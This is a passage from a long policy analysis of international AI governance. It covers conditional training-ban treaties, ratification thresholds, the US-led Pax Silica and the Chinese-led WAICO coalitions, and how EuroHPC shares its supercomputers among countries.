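A positive result may not be decisive either. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability probably lacks it, but a model which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests starting from the evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and designing practical tests that approximate it. Miotti and Wasil, who have also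 drafted treaty proposals, want developers to prove that their systems are safe.

Who bears the burden of proof matters more than the wording of the trigger, because most test results will probably be ambiguous for some years. An ambiguous result lets the developer continue if the institutes have to prove danger, but stops it if the developer has to prove safety. Two governments could sign a conditional treaty with opposite expectations about this and find out only when the first hard case arrived.

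The network's voting rule raises a similar problem. If every institute had to agree to a pause, the leading country's institute could block it to protect its own companies, but if any single institute could order one, a government could use it to hold up a foreign competitor. The institutes are also unequal. The main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, and American developers released 59 notable models last year, according to Delo. Britain's institute has nearly $90 million, and British developers released one. China has no specialised central body for AI safety, so it would have to create one before it could take part on equal terms.

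Whether a conditional treaty is enough depends mainly on whether clear evidence of danger will appear in time to act on it. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's methods can keep very capable systems under control, and want development to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. If they are right, restrictions triggered by a dangerous model failing an audit would come too late. But if dangerous abilities appear gradually, with early signs in weaker models, a conditional treaty would protect people almost as well as a ban, and governments could sign it much sooner.

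### The willing few, or everyone at once?

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that an agreement can become deeper if it starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits others one after another. If every state joins at the beginning, the reluctant ones help write the rules and keep them weak.

The order in which states join can affect how strict an agreement becomes. Suppose ten states each prefer a different level of strictness, from 1 to 10, and two-thirds of the members must approve each change of one level. If all ten start together with no rules, they raise the strictness to level 4 and stop, because only six states want level 5 or higher. If the four strictest states found the agreement instead, they settle on level 8. When the other six join later, the enlarged group has enough votes to relax the rules to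 level 7 but no further, because only six members want level 6 or lower. The rules therefore end up three levels stricter than if all ten had started together.

The example assumes that the latecomers want to join. A state that prefers level 1 might accept level 7 to get computing time or chips. It would have no such reason to join a plain ban, and could keep training any AI systems it wanted outside the ban.

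Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that breadth comes at the expense of depth only if all members must adopt the same level of policy. If levels can differ, a reluctant state can join at level 2 while a keen one stays at level 9. The Montreal Protocol did something similar when it gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits. On this view, a small founding group needlessly gives up whatever the reluctant states would have contributed.

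Gilligan's argument applies well to some AI obligations, such as reporting, where wide membership makes sense. A country with no large data centres could report its chip imports once a year while the United States reported every large training run, and both would add to what the members know. The argument applies badly to a training ban, where a single strict rule makes sense. If one country may train at a hundred times everyone else's limit, its limit determines how dangerous the most advanced system can be, and developers elsewhere have a reason to move there.

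Starting small may not work for a ban, because the most willing states may not be the ones with leading AI developers. Ten governments without such developers could agree on a very strict limit and not stop a single large training run. Scher and colleagues therefore choose the founding states by capability. They start with the United States and China, where companies do most of the advanced work, and expect the influence of these two countries to bring in nearly all the others. Newcomers could not loosen the rules as they did in the example, because amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council.

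That solves the problem of dilution but leaves the agreement dependent on two particular governments, and Trump has so far shown no interest in slowing down. Other countries can still prepare for a change of mind, for example by adopting a common reporting format, training inspectors and paying for research on checking chips. These steps would be useful even if a ban never followed.

### How many must ratify?

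A threshold for entry into force protects the states that act first. Suppose that Arvenia would stop its large training runs if its main rivals did too. If the treaty bound each state as soon as it ratified, Arvenia would lose business and talent to its rivals for as long as they delayed, so it would wait for them, and they would wait for it. With a threshold, Arvenia can ratify now and know that it won't have to stop until enough others have ratified as well. Drafters have set thresholds in very different ways:

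| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | In force in 1989 |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | 44 named states | Still not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including developed countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force in 2005 |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Five signatories, including three member states | Not in force in September 2026 |

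The Council of Europe's AI convention has the easiest condition. It takes effect three months after the fifth ratification, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. At least three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. In September 2026 the convention still needed four more ratifications, and at least three had to come from member states because the EU is not one.

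New signatures have come faster than ratifications. Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, explains that a government gains prestige by signing without having to change its laws at once. Ratification brings closer the day when a conference of the parties starts to interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out. The main obstacle is probably that governments have little to lose by waiting, since a threshold of five is low for an organisation with 46 member states.

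The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went to the other extreme. Before it could enter into force, it required ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. This made some sense, because a test ban without the countries most able to build a bomb would have achieved much less. But it gave each of the 44 a veto, however small its nuclear programme. The United States and China signed but never ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 other countries have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. They have nevertheless built most of its monitoring network, which has detected North Korean tests.

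The Montreal Protocol counted shares of consumption, so a small country could not hold up the treaty. Under such a rule, a state has a veto if its share is larger than the share that may stay outside, which is one-third of the total when the threshold is two-thirds.

States can also acquire a veto when others drop out, as happened with Kyoto. The United States produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the treaty's 55 per cent threshold, and Russia about 17 per cent. Without the United States, the remaining developed countries had 64 per cent, but only 47 per cent if Russia stayed out too. Russia could therefore decide whether the treaty took effect, and it waited until late 2004 to ratify. By then, the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin had publicly linked the two issues.

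An AI treaty could take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's AI chips. Suppose one country has 50 per cent of them, a second has 25, and everyone else shares the remaining 25. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the treaty could start without the second country, and its members would stop while a developer near the frontier carried on. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the treaty could not start without the second country, which could then demand large concessions for joining. Every threshold has one of these problems. For a ban, the higher threshold is probably better despite the leverage it gives the second country, since a treaty without that country might not be worth having. For an agreement on reporting, the lower one is better because members gain something from each other's reports regardless of who stays out.

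Drafters can reduce a holdout's leverage by letting the states that have ratified decide, after a fixed date, to bring the treaty into force without it. The test-ban treaty lacks this option. Its members can hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but these conferences cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify.

Grace periods can also make joining easier for states that are unlikely to do much harm. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay was available only to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Without that condition, a country could have used the delay to build up a large industry. An AI treaty with a grace period would need a similar limit on chips, or companies could move their training to a country where the rules did not yet apply.

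### The rush before the rules begin

If states know when a limit will take effect, they have a reason to do what it restricts before then. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. France carried out six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China carried out its last in July 1996. Both countries then signed the treaty.

With AI, even a short gap could matter. During the talks in the third stage, a developer with 100,000 H100s could realistically perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, roughly 350 times the limit in the MIRI draft. The draft lets people keep using current AI that is safe, so the developer might well keep the finished model. This allowance makes the ban easier for companies to accept but also rewards them for finishing a large run just before the ban takes effect. A developer in a hurry may also cut its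 safety work, as in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Another gap opens once the agreement begins, because inspectors cannot register every chip on the first day. Scher and colleagues start with the largest groups of chips. Their schedule roughly follows the time that each group would need, at full speed, to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Registration |
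|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A group of chips of most sizes would have to be registered before it could complete a prohibited run on its own, but the largest sites could complete one within a few hours. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track all groups above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. Someone could also combine small groups. Ten groups of 100 chips, brought together on day 10, could reach the limit by about day 22, long before their registration was due, so inspectors would need to monitor the movement of chips as well as chips already in place.

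Drafters can reduce the rush during negotiations by choosing an earlier reference date. The Montreal Protocol measured its cuts from consumption in 1986, the year before governments adopted it, so most countries could not get a larger allowance by consuming more while they waited. An AI treaty could forbid the use of any model trained above the limit after the talks began. Inspectors would then have to establish when the developer trained the model, which may be difficult if the developer kept poor records or falsified them.

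The United States and China could also agree not to start unusually large training runs while they negotiate. This would be a temporary version of the ban, without the inspections meant to make it trustworthy. It might still work for the largest sites. Satellites can find a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents because it gives off a great deal of heat and usually has its own electrical substation. Finding out what its chips are being used for is harder, and the two governments would have to rely on spies, informants and each other's word until inspectors could enter the building.

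## How have states joined the American-led and Chinese-led AI coalitions?

While the United States and China negotiate with each other, each has also gathered partners. The American-led coalition, Pax Silica, covers the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) covers cooperation and governance more broadly. A state can partly join Pax Silica by signing one of its texts without the others, whereas WAICO has a single founding agreement.

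### How Pax Silica grew

Seven governments signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in Washington in December 2025. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, lists them as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands attended the summit without signing, but some accounts treated it as a member. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the country with the founders, and the Spanish think tank Elcano, in *Pax Silica*, calls it the only formal member from the European Union.

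The Dutch government signed the declaration to join the American-led Pax Silica initiative in June 2026, according to *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, an article on the Polish news site XYZ.pl. It is easy to assume the Netherlands joined earlier, because ASML's machines make the country hard to leave out of any chip coalition. The delay probably made little practical difference, because the Dutch already restricted ASML's sales to China under their own law.

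Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the US-led supply chain pact in January 2026, and India followed on 20 February. Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described India's signing ceremony as another sign that New Delhi and Washington were repairing relations after a difficult year. Elcano's analysts had attributed India's absence from the launch to its lack of frontier capability at any critical stage of the chip industry. India is very unlikely to have developed that capability in the ten weeks after the launch, so either the entry requirement was looser than it appeared or Washington changed it. Sweden, the Philippines and Norway joined in the following months.

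The largest group joined at the second summit, in late June. The European Commission signed for the EU, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed individually, which raises a legal question about who can commit EU countries to what. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the US State Department counted ten new countries that week. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America, puts the membership after the summit at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. The two figures agree if ITIF included the EU and left out Taiwan, which Elcano had listed as a guest.

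By then, Lithuania was considering whether to join. The Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a briefing note of 28 August, explains that Washington was offering like-minded states the declaration and a separate agreement on critical minerals. The foreign ministry had cleared both texts with five other ministries and expected them to attract investment and help Lithuania's laser and photonics companies get into chip supply chains. The note lists no costs or new duties, which fairly reflects what the declaration contains.

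### Three texts with different signatories

The *Pax Silica Declaration* mostly expresses its signatories' views and intentions. They envision cooperating on investment security, want to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, and hope to build trusted data centres and cable networks. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices such as dumping. On keeping technology from those who should not have it, they only "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing the policies each of them already has.

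The signatories make an equally loose offer in return. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of technology behind AI, but they don't specify a quantity of chips, a price or a place in the queue, or explain who decides which partners are trusted. The text has no provision on breach, disputes or withdrawal. If Arvenia signed it and then let a Chinese company buy its only gallium refinery, the other signatories could complain that Arvenia had ignored the spirit of the agreement, but they would struggle to identify a provision it had violated.

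The second text is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It had 35 signatories when it launched on 25 June 2026, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), and ITIF still counted 35 in August. It goes further into domestic policy than the declaration does, because its signatories support regulation that promotes innovation and investment. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and intend to help companies invest in data centres and widen access to computing power. MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. But a government with a strict AI law could sign it and argue that clear rules attract investment, and nobody is responsible for judging that claim.

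Estonia joined Pax Silica in part on 25 June by signing the statement on AI and becoming an observer, without signing the founding declaration. In *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), published by Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the minister nevertheless welcomed "Estonia's accession". This is the least risky kind of open partial adherence, because as an observer Estonia gets no chips or machines that it could misuse. The main danger is that people count Estonia twice or misclassify it, as they did with the Netherlands.

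Ten governments signed the third text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today reproduced the full declaration, whose substance is mostly two definitions. Sensitive technologies are those whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems, communications and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend. A footnote explains that, for some participants, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

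The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover innovation-friendly policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains, and the security of AI itself. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. May 2027 is therefore a reasonable date to check whether the groups have produced any rules.

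| Text | Signatories | Main undertaking | What a signatory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Coordinate on supply chains, investment security and unfair trade | An effort to give trusted partners access to AI technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement (June 2026) | 35 | Favour innovation-friendly AI rules | Possible joint research, investment and computing access |
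| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 | Treat the protection of key technologies and infrastructure as a shared task | A part in five proposed working groups |

Fewer states join as the subject moves from growth towards security. In the San Francisco text, the signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which is close to describing a weakest-link problem. Careless customs officers at a single port could let restricted chips through, whatever the other nine governments did. But the signatories did not agree to inspect each other's ports or report suspicious shipments. Washington tightened its chip licensing the following day through a national rule.

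The Financial Times, as relayed by UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the next week, but there seems to have been no announcement since that they did. If they sign later, they will accept definitions that ten governments have already settled, much as latecomers do in the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. But the founders have not yet written any strict rules that newcomers could weaken.

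A signatory that displeases Washington could still suffer for it. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner based on what that partner can contribute. The valuable benefits, such as export licences, investment and projects, come through these agreements, and the American government can withhold any of them without showing that anyone broke the declaration. A smaller member has no similar leverage over the United States, and the declaration gives it no way to insist on the access it hoped for.

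So far Pax Silica has few benefits to withhold. Bean found few tangible results after the June summit, listing a training programme with Stanford University, a pilot project to improve the tracking of goods through Panama's ports, a planned industrial zone in the Philippines, and an investment fund that might draw on Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati money. He thought the coalition needed firm investments or purchase agreements by its first anniversary, in December 2026, to be credible. His doubts carry some weight because he supports the coalition and calls it the best-placed group of its kind.

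### The chip tiers of 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A middle-tier government could about double its limit by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with American policy.

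This was a form of staged accession in which a middle-tier government knew what it had to do at each step to get more chips, and how many it would get. It also knew that Washington regarded it as second-tier. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the tiers had damaged relations with dozens of countries.

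Pax Silica's membership differs considerably from the chip rule's withdrawn ranking. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier, but all five signed the San Francisco Declaration. Canada was in the top tier, but Bean lists its exclusion among the criticisms of Pax Silica. This is probably because the chip rule graded countries largely by how safely they would handle American technology, whereas Pax Silica seeks partners that can contribute something. Elcano's *Pax Silica* points to Emirati sovereign wealth, Israeli venture capital and Singapore's role in finance and logistics.

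A country that invests heavily may still fail to keep chips from being smuggled. The same analysis reports that China had been getting limited numbers of advanced chips through smuggling routes that included the United Arab Emirates. Admitting countries for what they contribute gives Washington more capital and minerals, but it also brings into the inner circle some governments that US officials had judged, less than two years earlier, to need a cap on chips.

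Elcano's analysts think that Pax Silica still has two ranks, allies and clients. Allies help build the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis, while clients can buy chips and services on terms that Washington sets. The American government could plausibly favour allies in a shortage, but the declaration doesn't promise them priority. In the month of the launch, Washington also authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved customers in China, the coalition's main rival. Chinese customers could therefore apply to buy a specific chip, while coalition members had an assurance that others would try to give them access.

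### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The first 29 members signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times.

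Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). This brought the total to 37, and in November it was 38. Nearly all the founding members therefore signed within about two weeks, while Pax Silica took more than six months to reach 25.

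WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement creates an international organisation, and in November every member except China still had to approve it domestically, whereas states joined Pax Silica by signing. WAICO's more binding form has not brought heavier obligations, at least in anything China has announced. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and tries to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It mentions no limit on training, no reporting duty and no penalty.

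The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that the Council can create working groups and grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Entry appears to be easy, as PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states. Members' influence will depend on how the Council votes and who pays for the Secretariat, because a country that provided most of the money could have considerable influence even if every member had an equal vote.

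The most definite benefit so far is training. The July conference offered developing countries 5,000 places in specialised AI training, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. If China spread the places evenly over the 37 other founding members, each would get about 135. That could matter to Togo or Laos, where a hundred trained officials might make up most of the government's AI expertise. However, China's account of the signing contains no offer of shared computing.

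At least one member, Kazakhstan, wants WAICO to do more. The President of Kazakhstan's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reports that Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure. He proposed a network of AI schools, common standards for testing AI systems and a permanent panel of experts on regulation, and offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. If WAICO adopted common testing standards, it would begin the kind of work that the safety agreements discussed earlier need, without any member having to give up a training run.

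For now, a defector could do WAICO little harm. A member that skipped the meetings would lose its training places, and the others would carry on. A defector could also do little harm to Pax Silica's declarations, but it could do more to the supply chain they cover, which depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips.

### Can a state belong to both?

Nothing in Pax Silica's three texts or China's account of WAICO forbids a state from joining both groups. None of the ten San Francisco signatories is among the WAICO members named by the Chinese foreign ministry, The Straits Times and Fudan University, but overlap is still possible because the ministry named only a few of the 29 original signatories. Overlap is most likely among the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which has the lightest commitments.

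Indonesia comes close to having a place in both coalitions. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs signed the WAICO agreement in July. Bean reports that the second phase of the American port-tracking project is also meant to include Indonesia, although the country has not joined Pax Silica. Vietnam is in a similar position. It signed the WAICO agreement, and its chip assembly and testing industry has grown with American, South Korean and Japanese investment. Kazakhstan also has an interest in both groups. Tokayev advertised its critical minerals and energy in Shanghai, and Pax Silica's founders want to secure both resources.

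A government loses nothing by dealing with both sides as long as neither asks for much. It can send officials to China for training and look to American partners for investment in its ports. The San Francisco Declaration could make this harder if members become obliged to act on its definitions. Its signatories count "hostile control" of a port or a communications network as a danger to them all, and a working group might ask members to keep certain Chinese companies out. A state with Chinese-built ports would then have to choose between the two sides, and might prefer the outer layers of Pax Silica for that reason.

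### Trusted supply, closed groups and dependence

Washington's case begins with China's position in minerals. Elcano estimates that China mines 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 per cent. Beijing has already restricted some mineral exports, placing controls on gallium and germanium in 2023. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" and denied wanting to isolate any country, according to VOA. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the initiative, wanted a supply chain without single points of failure, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

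Signing Pax Silica does very little to reduce dependence on Chinese refining. Elcano expects some of that dependence to last at least a decade even if other countries build alternatives. Pax Silica's usefulness therefore depends on how many refineries and factories its members build. Washington also aims to spread its approach to regulation. In testimony reported by New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, Helberg said that the United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist burdensome regulation that reached across borders. A coalition with that outlook would be hard to turn into one that limits AI training, even though its members control most of the hardware that such a limit would need.

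The day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings. Xi Jinping had made the point more gently in July, when he told the Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

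This is partly fair, since Washington chose whom to invite and left out most developing countries. But WAICO can easily be open because it mainly offers meetings and training. A group that shares scarce chips has to exclude some countries or at least ration what they get, and WAICO would face the same choice if China ever put a large amount of computing power into it. China's mineral controls also suggest that it is willing to exclude buyers when it has something they need.

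The harshest European criticism of membership in Pax Silica comes from an article by the French outlet Mediapart, published in Spanish by infoLibre as *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, which accuses the EU of accepting an advanced form of vassalage. It quotes Benjamin Bürbaumer, who teaches at Sciences Po Bordeaux and thinks the United States wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to customers who can pay. Elcano's analysts argue more calmly that Washington prefers to deal with European countries one at a time because a divided Europe has less bargaining power.

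The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty", and notes that the Commission had just adopted a package of laws with that purpose. Helberg, by contrast, told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" could encourage states to invest in duplicate and inefficient technology, and that Pax Silica would help to shape an American alternative, as XYZ.pl reports. The declaration's wording is loose enough that the two sides could sign it with nearly opposite hopes.

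Europe already depended on American chips and cloud companies before June 2026, and refusing to sign the declaration would not have ended that. The more serious risk is that membership discourages Europeans from building anything of their own, but there is little sign of this yet. In December, the leaders of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland, all Pax Silica members, pledged with those of France and Croatia to narrow Europe's gap with the United States and China in AI. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that ASML and the French developer Mistral would build computing infrastructure in Europe as part of the effort. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, which suggests she did not think signing the declaration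 guaranteed Europe's supply.

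## Can members of a bloc, or single companies, join separately?

When the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed in their own names. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI while Congress has not, and AI companies sign safety pledges individually. In each case, a member of a larger body makes its own commitment. The value of that commitment depends largely on whether the member controls what it promises.

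### How countries share EuroHPC's machines

EuroHPC buys supercomputers jointly with countries that choose to take part. Albania became the 36th in June 2025, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*. A country applies to the Governing Board, accepts the statutes in writing and explains how its own plans fit in. Countries outside the EU can apply if they have association agreements with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or with the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital infrastructure.

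The founding rules, in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), allocate computing time in proportion to payment. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a top-class machine, and up to 35 per cent for a mid-range one. The host country, or a group of countries that share the hosting, pays the rest, and the countries in a group divide their computing time among themselves. The EU's share of the time is open to users from every EU country and from countries associated with either programme, so researchers can apply to use a machine that their own government did not help to buy.

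The EU holds half the votes on the Governing Board and must cast them as a block. On administrative questions, such as admitting a new member, the participating states split the other half equally, so each of 36 states has about 1.4 per cent. Only EU countries vote alongside the Commission on which machines to buy and who will host them. For later decisions about a particular machine, such as choosing its supplier, the countries that fund it vote in proportion to their contributions, and a decision needs 75 per cent of all votes. The EU can therefore block any decision, but to pass one it needs the support of countries that supplied at least half of the states' money.

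A member that stops paying loses its vote until it pays, and the board can expel it. The others don't have to cover its share. Any member can leave with six months' notice, though it still owes whatever the board approved before then. These fairly mild rules suit shared computing because a defector can do little harm to it.

Countries outside the EU get less than full membership of EuroHPC, as they cannot host a supercomputer or vote on where it goes. The United Kingdom already had access for research through its association with Horizon Europe, according to *UK joins European supercomputing initiative* (2024). Joining in May 2024 gave it a larger role in the part of EuroHPC that Horizon Europe funds, which UKRO's *UK Joins the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* values at £770 million over 2021–2027. The UK has mostly joined a research programme, because the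 EU's money for buying supercomputers comes from Digital Europe.

### What Norway gets for €20 million

Norway is outside the EU but is helping to buy LUMI-AI, a new supercomputer, with Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Czechia. The total budget is just over €612 million, half from EuroHPC and half from the six countries, according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers. Norway is paying €20.4 million, about 3.3 per cent of the total. Sigma2 puts Norway's share of the machine at just over 3 per cent, equivalent to having all of it for 12 days a year.

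On the existing LUMI supercomputer, a national committee distributes Norway's quota, and Norwegian researchers can also apply for time from EuroHPC's half, according to Sigma2. If LUMI-AI works the same way, Norway's money mainly buys a guaranteed amount of computing time that researchers from other countries cannot take. Norwegian researchers could have competed for time in EuroHPC's half even if Norway had not paid.

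Countries can buy in late, and regions can join too. The Netherlands joined the LUMI supercomputer group after the machine was running and received a national share, according to LUMI. Flanders, a region of Belgium, contributed €3.5 million. VSC, the Flemish supercomputing centre, expected this to at least double the region's available computing capacity for five years.

Shared machines would complicate a limit on training. Suppose LUMI-AI had as much computing power as 10,000 H100s. Norway's 12 days on the machine, at a realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, would allow about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. If Norwegian researchers used them all to train one model, it would be unclear whether Norway or the country hosting the machine had broken the limit. Drafters should probably hold the host responsible, because inspectors would visit the host's building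 and only the host could switch the machine off.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

In 2024, the EU extended EuroHPC's work to AI factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with a data centre and support services. The EU pays up to half of the supercomputer's cost, according to a Council statement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). Countries without a factory can have an "antenna", an office that connects local users to a machine elsewhere. European Newsroom reported that Belgium, whose bid for a factory had failed, was one of 13 countries to get an antenna. The Belgian antenna has a budget of €10 million and links users to LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany, according to Belnet's *AI Factory Antenna connects Belgian organisations to European AI infrastructure*.

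The terms changed again in January 2026, with the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). It provides for AI gigafactories, for which the EU expects to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. Companies will supply most of the money:

| Facility | The EU pays up to | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of purchase and running costs | Host country or countries |
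| Top-class or AI factory supercomputer | 50% of purchase and running costs | Host country or countries |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the computing equipment | Participating states at least match the EU; a consortium pays the remainder and all running costs |

If the computing equipment cost €3 billion, the EU would pay at most €510 million. Participating states would pay at least as much, leaving the consortium to pay up to €1.98 billion. The EU and the states would each receive 17 per cent of the computing time, and the consortium could sell or use the other 66 per cent.

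Because public funders may own only a small share of a gigafactory, the regulation gives them vetoes. A body made up of the Commission and the states that paid must approve any sensitive deal that gives foreign organisations access, any major change of ownership and any move of critical assets out of the EU. An EU country must also promise its money before EuroHPC invites bids. This partly solves the problem that entry-into-force thresholds address, because a government can't wait to see whether someone else will pay.

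The regulation also creates a new stage between outsider and member. A country outside the EU can sign a cooperation agreement that sets out how companies controlled by people or firms based there may join a consortium or use a gigafactory. Norway could help pay for a gigafactory and get computing time in return, but the gigafactory must be in an EU country.

### Who can sign for Europe?

The EU's treaties give some powers to the Union alone, leave others to its member countries, and split the rest. Trade policy belongs to the Union, so Germany cannot impose its own anti-dumping duty on Chinese chips. National security remains each country's responsibility. Export licensing is shared, with the EU keeping a common list of goods that need a licence and national authorities deciding whether to grant one. A country can also require licences for other goods for reasons of public security, and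 the Netherlands used that power to restrict exports of ASML's machines.

The separate signatures on Pax Silica therefore make sense, because the Commission can coordinate with Washington on dumping, while the Dutch government decides whether a particular machine leaves the Netherlands. France has not signed, so it has made no promise about its own export licences, but it will still apply whatever duties the EU adopts. American officials therefore have reason to check whether a signatory holds the relevant power before counting its signature as a commitment.

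Even a non-binding agreement needs internal approval before the EU can sign it. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council, which represents the national governments, had not approved it beforehand.

A treaty that covers both EU and national powers usually needs ratification by the EU and every member country, which gives each country a veto. Some countries share that veto with their regions. In October 2016, the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada for about two weeks. The EU has provisionally applied most of that agreement since 2017, but several member countries had still not ratified it eight years later. An AI treaty that limited both chip exports and military uses could face the same delay.

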